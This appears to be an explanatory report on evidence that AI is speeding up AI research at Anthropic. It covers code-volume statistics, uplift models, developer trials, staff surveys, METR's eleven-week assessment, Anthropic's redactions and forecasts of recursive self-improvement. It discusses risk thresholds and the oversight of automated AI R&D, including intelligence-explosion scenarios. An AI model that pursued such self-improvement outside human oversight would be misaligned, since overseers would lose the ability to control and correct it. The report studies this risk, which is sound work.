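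Choosing what to do next is harder to delegate to AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A Claude judge with access to the session's outcome rated the choice of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, above the researcher's in 51% of cases, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, in April, in 64%. The results show that models are improving at a skill that people still supply, but not that they have better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly.

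In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But its agents still finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so they could not yet do such work reliably on their own. OpenAI also reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to grow more slowly than either of those measures. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

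### Code volume

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites the company's October securities filing, in which daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. It had been 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

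These two statistics are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code and the total had grown 45-fold, people would be writing 4.5 times as much code as in 2024. Yet one employee told Anthropic in the spring that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. For people to write no more than they did in 2024, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. Either the share is well above 90%, or AI also writes much of the code credited to people.

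Neither figure measures research. In a post about the prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive by then, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very little value. METR's Thomas Kwa has seen colleagues use AI for code they would not have written by hand, such as a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, or code that redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

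### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026, Kwa nevertheless argued that the eightfold rise in code implies a researcher uplift of more than 2. The simplest version of the argument makes four assumptions:

- Researchers spent half their time coding before AI.
- AI speeds up only the coding.
- The new code is as useful and concise, line for line, as the old.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

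If coding and other work combine as in a Cobb–Douglas function, uplift follows from the growth in code:

researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

For eightfold growth and a share of one half, that is √8, or 2.83.

Eight times the code might be worth much less than this if thinking and experiments can't keep up. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with different values for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is of limited use without more of the other work, so researchers shift time from coding to other research. To still produce eight times as much code, they must produce 23 times as much per hour of coding, and uplift is 2.75. At an elasticity of 2, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend most of their time coding,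 and uplift is 2.91.

Under these assumptions, the elasticity cannot be zero. If it were, code would be useless without a matching amount of other work. Researchers used to spend half their time coding, so even infinitely fast coding could only double their other work, and they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code.

The answer is so stable because 8 happens to be close to e², or about 7.4, where the effect of the elasticity nearly vanishes. The stability disappears if the same formulas are applied to the third-quarter figure of 45:

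| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift with 8 times the code | Time now spent coding | Uplift with 45 times the code | Time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 17% | 3.7 | 4% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 2.83 | 50% | 6.7 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 83% | 12.2 | 96% |

The newer figure looks like much stronger evidence of acceleration, but it is less informative about the size of the uplift. It also makes the assumption about code quality harder to accept, since a fivefold rise in one quarter could easily include a lot of unneeded code.

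Even the calculation for 8 depends on that assumption. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, developers wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83, near the middle of that range, cuts the real growth in code from 8 to about 4.4. Kwa combines this with a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, and gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. But Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two, because most of the growth came after AI was already writing most of the code.

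Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa was relying too heavily on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has little value, the real growth is closer to 2.5, and the Cobb–Douglas formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and noted that any help with other work would raise the figure.

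In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI's effect on its overall pace was "well short of" a sustained doubling. That is compatible with Kwa's estimate, because researchers also need compute. An uplift of 2.83 makes research as a whole 1.77 times as fast under the labour–compute production function. In August, Anthropic still did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

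### Experiments on developers

METR's trial is the best-known reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR recruited experienced open-source developers and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with the tools, which is no longer a problem for Anthropic's staff. But better tools do not necessarily fix the developers' mistaken belief about their speed.

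METR repeated the experiment with newer models and published the results in its *Progress Report* (February 2026). It concluded that the newer models do speed developers up materially, but that the method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

When developers keep the tasks that AI speeds up most out of a trial, the trial makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. With AI, five of them take one hour each and the other five still take four. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 25, a speed-up of 1.6. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 24 hours by hand and 21 with AI, a speed-up of 1.14. The more AI helps, the more reason developers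 have to withhold tasks, so the measured effect could stay flat while the true effect grows.

Timing each task separately also overstates how long developers work when they run several agents at once. If two tasks each take two hours but run side by side, the timers record four hours for two hours of the developer's day. Researchers could avoid this by measuring everything a developer finishes in a week, but they would then need a way to compare the value of different tasks.

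METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method, using 5,305 records of coding sessions from seven of its technical staff. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These factors cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI, including some they would never have done without AI, so the factors probably far exceed the gain in a person's total useful output.

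### Asking the staff

In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated how AI had changed the value of their work, an effect that trials try to measure. They estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. They therefore expected the gain to keep growing, but more slowly. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the gap between believed and measured gains.

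Developers in the 2025 trial felt about 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it but were about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.4. Using that gap as a rough correction reduces the twofold gain for March 2026 to 1.4, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported that month to 2.8, which happens to match Kwa's estimate from code. But nobody knows whether people still overestimate by as much, or whether the error grows with the true gain.

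Anthropic's fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 people. They estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the question to those projects leaves out low-value extra work, which makes it better than a general question about productivity. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

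Earlier surveys at the company were smaller. For Claude Opus 4.6, 16 staff reported gains ranging from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. Without one answer of 700%, the mean would be about 115%. Reported gains have risen from 50% in August 2025 to fourfold in March 2026, but the people and the questions changed too, so the rate of growth means little.

METR criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and people are bad at such estimates. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

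For early warning, METR's more important objection is to the report's wider argument, which overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* repeats the point after taking planned corrections into account. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had asked staff whether the model could completely replace a junior researcher. Everyone could truthfully answer "no" even if research were already going twice as fast. METR recommended larger samples, more graded answers and measures that change earlier. METR later assessed Anthropic from the inside, using staff surveys among other evidence, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the company's current acceleration, as reported by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

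### Measures that companies could add

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which companies could take from records they already keep. One of the most useful would need new software to classify what researchers do on their screens and report how much time they spend on tasks such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI agents and checking the agents' output.

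Those numbers would help with the weakest part of Kwa's calculation. The share of time researchers now spend coding hardly matters with eight times the code, but with 45 times it helps distinguish an uplift of 4 from one of 12. The software wouldn't record thinking done away from the screen, and a change in the company's priorities could alter the shares without any change in AI. Researchers may also object to the surveillance.

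Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the capital share, which is spending on compute as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. This share should rise if AI replaces researchers, because money would move from salaries to chips, but companies also buy more chips for other reasons. A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If it triples its spending on compute and keeps its spending on staff the same, the share rises to 92%, even if AI does none of the research.

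How the company divides its compute is more informative, because automation should shift compute towards running models for its own researchers. The share of OpenAI's research compute used by internal coding agents has grown a hundredfold, as this would predict. That growth could reflect useful work or agents using more compute on the same tasks, so it is best read alongside the automation share.

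A fall in the number of researchers would be harder to explain away, but it might come very late. Until AI can do everything, people become more valuable as it takes over other parts of the work, and companies may hire more of them. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that headcount could stay high or even rise during automation.

Companies could also record how AI contributes to major decisions, such as launching a training run, and list the actions that agents may take without human approval. These records would show how much authority people have handed over, without relying on an AI rater. They are also commercially sensitive, and for some sensitive metrics, including AI's part in major decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

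### Which measures would move first

Measures of AI's contribution to research should change before capability trends do, partly because models built with AI's help take months to train and test. But these measures also rise after any improvement in models, even one that came entirely from a bigger training run, so an early rise doesn't show that progress will accelerate.

| Measure | When it would move relative to a capability trend | What else could move it |
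|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Long before, and now too near 100% to rise much | Engineers' habits |
| Code per engineer | Before | Wordy or low-value code |
| Automation share | Before, with most of the effect on output coming above 50% | A new AI rater, or work nobody needed |
| Tests of agents' success and judgment in research sessions | Before | Easier or harder tasks |
| OpenAI's "research intern" milestone | Before, but only once | The definition |
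| Staff estimates of uplift | Before | Enthusiasm and wording |
| Staff views on whether AI can replace a junior researcher | With or after | Where people set the bar |
| Developer trials | Before in principle, but results take months | Which people and tasks take part |
| Time savings estimated from session records | Before | Which tasks people give to AI |
| Researchers' time allocation | Before | Company priorities |
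| Compute for internal agents | Before | Wasteful agents |
| Capital share | No fixed order | Purchases of chips |
| Number of researchers | After | Funding and the job market |
| AI's part in major decisions, and its permissions | Probably with or after, once results have earned trust | Company policy |

Anthropic's code per engineer grew more than fivefold between the second and third quarters of 2026, when public capability records had stalled. If much of that code was useful research, it should improve models finished in late 2026 and early 2027. If capability scores in spring 2027 are back on the old trend, most of the extra code probably did little for capabilities.

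## The outside assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct evidence so far that AI-driven acceleration has begun. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and used that right to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative.

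METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was helping and its forecasts for a future model. METR saw scores for unreleased models, but Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. The assessment therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's own measurements. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

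### How much faster

METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic calculated the same kind of slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview in April, but METR's is much less sensitive to an error in the last score because it uses a full year of data after the breakpoint. An error of 2.5 points in that score now changes the later slope by roughly 2.5 points a year, while in April it would have changed it by 15 points a year.

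The interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of analysis method, and different methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. If the old pace was 14 points a year, a ratio of 1.1 would put Anthropic's models 1.4 points above the old trend after a year, which is too little to notice, while a ratio of 2.9 would put them almost 27 points above it. METR settled on a speed-up of about two, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

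One reason METR gives that the ratio could be too high is that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It includes about six months before the first reasoning models, when the ECI was rising only 6 points a year. For the industry as a whole, however, the jump that came with reasoning models makes up for those slow months. Six months at 6 points a year, a jump of 4.7 points, and thirteen months at 14 points a year add up to about 23 points in nineteen months. That is a little over 14 points a year, about the same as the industry's pace after reasoning models arrived.

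### Anthropic and the rest of the field

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's pace.

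Under the first reading, a fairly small error would be enough. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose 15 points a year before October 2025 and 1.9 times as fast afterwards. If its October 2025 score was four points too low, the true pace was 17.5 points a year before that date and 24.5 after it, a ratio of 1.4.

Public scores suggest that Anthropic was also catching up. Claude Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below the industry's trend line in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 6 points above it in November. Anthropic's score rose about 19 points in those nine months, 1.8 times the industry's old pace. The best score from any company rose by only 19 to 21 points a year between late 2025 and November 2026, or 1.4 to 1.5 times the old pace. Both calculations end with the same unusually high score, so the ratios could fall by spring. Still, they are close to METR's two ratios and don't use any of its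 private data.

The lower ratio is the better guide to how fast the frontier as a whole is moving, since a company that starts behind can speed up by adopting its competitors' methods. The higher ratio is more relevant to whether a company's own AI can speed up its research, but only if little of the speedup came from catching up.

### What unreleased models add

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the unreleased models on METR's chart rule out a single jump with Mythos Preview on an otherwise unchanged trend. Anthropic's progress can look like that on a chart of released models alone. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with one of its smaller Haiku models.

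An acceleration shows up late in released models because companies test and use them internally first. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 14 points a year until October 2025 and by 28 points a year after that, and the company releases every model after four months. In the year to October 2026, its released models would gain four months of progress at the old pace and eight at the new, about 23 points in all. The public would see progress 1.7 times as fast as before, when internal progress had actually doubled. If the company had lengthened the delay to six months during that year, the public would see progress only 1.3 times as fast.

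Mixing the two kinds of dates creates the opposite error. If an analyst dates older models by release and newer ones by first internal use, the newer ones appear four months too early relative to the older ones. In the example, a company that never accelerated would then seem to have sped up by a factor of 1.3.

Public ECI records stalled over the summer of 2026, but such records can miss progress in models that have not been announced. By 23 September METR had tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, almost seven weeks before Anthropic announced it. In its summary of those tests, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on a task that involves training a small language model quickly. METR's November assessment calls the same version "Model 3 Early".

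### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. For the pace in October 2026, it guesses AI accounts for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain.

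If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace. AI's 80% share of that increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. The remaining factors alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times.

AI can plausibly account for most of the current speed-up even if something else, such as a new training method, started it. The boost from a new method fades as researchers use up the easy gains, and AI may since have become the main reason that progress has stayed fast. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

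Ruling out one rival explanation still leaves others, including new methods, a larger staff and more computing power for experiments. METR had data on some of these, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted its reasons for crediting AI. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, though they can examine the 1.9 figure in some detail.

### Tadepalli's objection

METR's statement about training compute does not cover the compute Anthropic uses to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this omission matters a great deal. When AI lets researchers come up with and code more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to also give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

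The argument uses Greenblatt's equation, in which research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this equation, the benefit of an extra unit of compute depends on the ratio of compute to labour. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the price of compute stays the same, the company does best by using four times as much experiment compute, which restores the original ratio. Research then goes four times as fast, with a factor of 2.1 coming from labour and 1.9 from compute.

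Since the two factors multiply, Tadepalli in effect divides the credit according to their exponents, 55% for AI and 45% for compute. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli then applies this split to METR's 80%, which attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute and leaves 20% unexplained.

The result depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added. The table below extends the calculation to smaller increases, again for researchers who have become four times as productive. Compute is measured relative to what it would have been if it had kept growing at its old rate.

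| Experiment compute | Research speed | AI's share of the gain from labour and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration, if labour and compute explain 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra | 2.1 times | 100% | 80% |
| 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 79% | 63% |
| 2 times | 2.9 times | 71% | 57% |
| 2.8 times | 3.4 times | 62% | 50% |
| 4 times | 4 times | 55% | 44% |

AI's share falls below half only if experiment compute grew to more than about 2.8 times its old trend. The last column also assumes that METR counted the effect of extra experiment compute in AI's 80%. If METR counted it in the other 20%, Tadepalli's calculation subtracts it twice.

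Tadepalli acknowledges that the constant-cost assumption is probably false. To get more experiment compute, Anthropic must buy scarce chips or take them from training runs and paying customers. If each extra unit costs more than the last, Anthropic would add less compute, and more of the credit would go to AI. By Tadepalli's figures, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling of experiment compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling.

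Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute to its researchers. For AI to get 80% of the credit, it would need to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this implausible because frontier companies pay close attention to how they allocate compute. A larger exponent on labour would also help METR's case, since AI's share equals that exponent under full adjustment. But Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests an exponent below 0.55.

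Anthropic researchers' comments to METR could support either side. One said people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another described trying many more experiments at once. Both practices use more compute. But a third said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". If compute had grown in step with researchers' productivity, it should not have become more of a bottleneck.

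Tadepalli and METR may disagree partly about what to credit to AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR credited AI with the benefits of extra experiment compute because Anthropic had little reason to add that compute until AI sped up its researchers. If so, both could be right about what happened. The distinction still matters because an intelligence explosion requires acceleration that would continue with a fixed stock of chips. If compute had stayed on its old trend, the same fourfold productivity gain would have made research about twice as fast instead of four times as fast. Tadepalli also concludes that limits on research compute would slow AI progress more than METR's attribution implies.

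### The data that would decide between them

The most useful missing figure is the growth of Anthropic's experiment compute before and after October 2025. Suppose this compute used to triple every year, as in Kwa's estimate for research compute, and researchers then became four times as productive within a year. If experiment compute only tripled again that year, none of the acceleration came from extra compute, and METR's 80% could be right. Under Tadepalli's full adjustment, experiment compute would have grown twelvefold. AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once compute growth exceeds about 8.5-fold.

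In September, Anthropic proposed that frontier companies publish three measurements, including compute allocation, and gave a snapshot of its own allocation. One snapshot cannot show growth, but a series that separated experiments from final training runs could settle much of this dispute. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

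A reliable measurement of researcher uplift would also help. Researchers need an uplift of only 3 to triple the pace of algorithmic progress if experiment compute keeps up with them, but more than 7 if it stays on its old trend. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their uplift from internal models at about 12, which fits the second case better. If compute had kept up, an uplift of 12 would have made research twelve times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with capability progress that has only doubled in pace. But staff estimates are often too high, and a true uplift of 3 or 4 would fit Tadepalli's account.

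### What the redactions hide

According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it was not allowed to describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they could show whether the speed-up came from research or from something else. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

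Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. METR describes the redacted evidence more cautiously, saying that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. A second team with the same data might therefore reach a different figure for AI's share without either team making an error.

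In an earlier redaction, Anthropic left out how uncertain it was about its speed-up from AI. The public version of its August risk report put the speed-up below twofold, and readers could reasonably have assumed it was well below. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

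METR also disclosed two potential conflicts of interest. It says that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. These disclosures make the assessment more credible but don't replace the missing evidence.

Other people would need to see the same data. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to what its own risk-assessment teams have. If these evaluators disagreed about AI's share, the public would learn how much METR's figure depended on METR's judgment, even if the underlying data stayed secret.

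### Reactions

METR's findings surprised many people who follow AI closely, including METR's own team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz also lists Ryan Greenblatt among those surprised. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and in April he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff were getting four hours' worth of work done in each hour. Lifland and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project had to revise their model of AI progress. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave under a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November.

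Some of this surprise comes from comparing Anthropic with its own past. If AI also accounts for 80% of the field's 1.4-fold speed-up, it has made the field about 1.3 times as fast, the top of Greenblatt's range. This comparison is rough because METR's attribution covers only Anthropic.

Mowshowitz was not surprised and changed his views only slightly. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for some time, and Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. Cotra, by contrast, considers METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version either, so her reaction is not independent evidence of what it contains.

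In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, because the models are better at research than he had realised and are improving faster. But he became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow automation. Such an explosion depends on whether better models produce more research labour, whether that labour produces more research, and whether that research produces better models. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first link and weaker evidence for the other two.

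Davidson adds that the acceleration remains even if one doubts AI's role in it. If models contributed little to the research, ordinary research effort must have produced more progress than people expected. The last link in the loop, from research effort to AI progress, would then be stronger than they thought, even if the first, from AI to research, is weaker.

Others doubt that the gains extend to open-ended research. METR is uncertain how progress on well-specified tasks relates to broader ability, and in its time-horizon update two weeks later, it found models much weaker at tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. The weak results on judgment make it less likely that Anthropic could soon sustain the faster pace without people choosing what to investigate,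 though they do not contradict the doubling there. METR also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

### Bottlenecks in the coming year

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments during that year. Anthropic redacted the details of this analysis and METR published no forecasts for future models, so readers cannot tell whether METR expects the pace to reach 2.5 times or 5 times the old one.

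O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that AI can cut the time needed to write code and find bugs from days to hours, but testing an idea still takes computing time, electricity and clean data. As researchers speed up, progress is therefore limited more by hardware and by checking results. Tadepalli reads METR's finding about experiment compute differently, suggesting that there may be no shortage because Anthropic can add compute as its researchers speed up, which requires it to keep obtaining chips.

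The dispute over experiment compute also affects how much evidence the past year provides about later bottlenecks. Davidson argues that the past year rules out the strongest form of the bottleneck view, in which faster growth in labour achieves little unless compute growth speeds up too. He assumes that compute growth did not speed up, but if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic gave its researchers much more experiment compute as AI made them faster, the past year did not test that view. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. He also considers the possibility that many of the best new algorithms work only in larger training runs, in which case research would slow once a company could no longer enlarge those runs.

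## How forecasts and warning thresholds based on these signals have fared

Forecasters were using most of these signals long before METR's team went to Anthropic, and enough time has passed to compare their predictions for specific dates with what happened. The best-known forecast from 2025 overestimated the pace of progress, while several prominent forecasts from 2026 underestimated it. Anthropic has also based a safety policy threshold on one of the signals, and the threshold has become hard to apply now that the company's estimates are close to it.

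### A checklist from early 2025

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, the AI blogger Steve Newman described the slowest and fastest paths he could defend towards AI that can replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, models improve mainly at self-contained tasks with clear answers, agents mostly disappoint, and problems that take people more than a few hours are especially hard. On the fast path, agents become truly useful in 2026, though Newman had trouble imagining such AI arriving before the end of 2028. He expected major progress on nearly all his indicators in 2026 if the fast path was correct.

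Newman's checklist has not settled whether AI is on the fast path or the slow path. Performance on long tasks has matched the fast path, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours by February 2026. On the slow path, AI would also speed up researchers by at most a factor of two, and Kwa's estimate for Anthropic passed that in July 2026. But tasks without clear answers look more like the slow path, since METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in November.

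Newman thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research. His most accurate prediction was that people outside the leading companies probably wouldn't be able to tell. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the speedup, and most of its best evidence is still secret.

### AI 2027 and the 25-minute horizon

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, depicts AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. One of its graphs showed the 80% time horizon rising along a faster-than-exponential curve to four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, one commentator called this strong evidence against the curve. A co-author of the scenario replied that the graph simplified their model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's central path.

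The commentator was right about the curve. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of what the curve predicted. But the 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so reading GPT-5's result as a sign that AI was slowing down would have been a mistake. The estimate of GPT-5's 80% horizon was also very imprecise. In METR's November update, growth stayed fast but did not speed up again, so it is still unclear whether growth is faster than exponential.

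Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. The grade depends on how the predictions are weighted, since the median for individual predictions was 84%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same calculation gives August 2027 to the end of 2028.

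By November, *AI 2027* looked too slow in another respect. Lifland and colleagues calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* had therefore overestimated the models' capabilities but underestimated their effect on research, perhaps because less capable models help researchers more than it assumed. However, the 1.7 compares Anthropic with its own past, and a similar calculation for the whole field gives about 1.3, which might remove the five-month lead.

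### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later she abandoned the forecast as much too low. Nobody had yet measured a 24-hour horizon, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and she no longer believed that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

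She had forecast too little progress because she relied on the average trend since 2019. Her new guess of more than 100 hours by the end of the year may be too high. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, they would grow from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours in November 2025 to about 60 hours by then. METR's November result of about a work week is close to the top of her January range, so her original forecast was poor but not absurd.

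Cotra also suspects that the time horizon will stop being useful for forecasting. A one-hour bug fix is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months is often a collection of smaller jobs. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project while others did the pieces, and they might make progress on projects of any length. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. To the extent it does, AI could become able to run very long projects without any warning from the measured horizon.

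The AI Futures Project also relied on time horizons. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo now thought horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

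At a constant four-month doubling time, an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026 would reach a work year of 2,000 hours only in September 2029. That forecast, with its median of mid-2028, therefore seems to assume that growth will speed up considerably.

By August, the group had more doubts about the indicator. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, after subtracting 1 to isolate AI's contribution, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as a doubling. Their forecasts hardly changed, but they were somewhat more confident in them. METR's assessment less than three months later showed that, even with better methods, they had again expected too little progress.

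Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which also looks too low for Anthropic. Even the top of that range would mean AI added only 30% to the old pace, less than half the 70% that METR's estimates imply. His forecast fits the field as a whole much better. Forecasters who relied on public releases would also have underestimated the speed-up, because the lasting change in pace that Mowshowitz sees is clear only when unreleased models are included.

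### The AI Futures Project's November update

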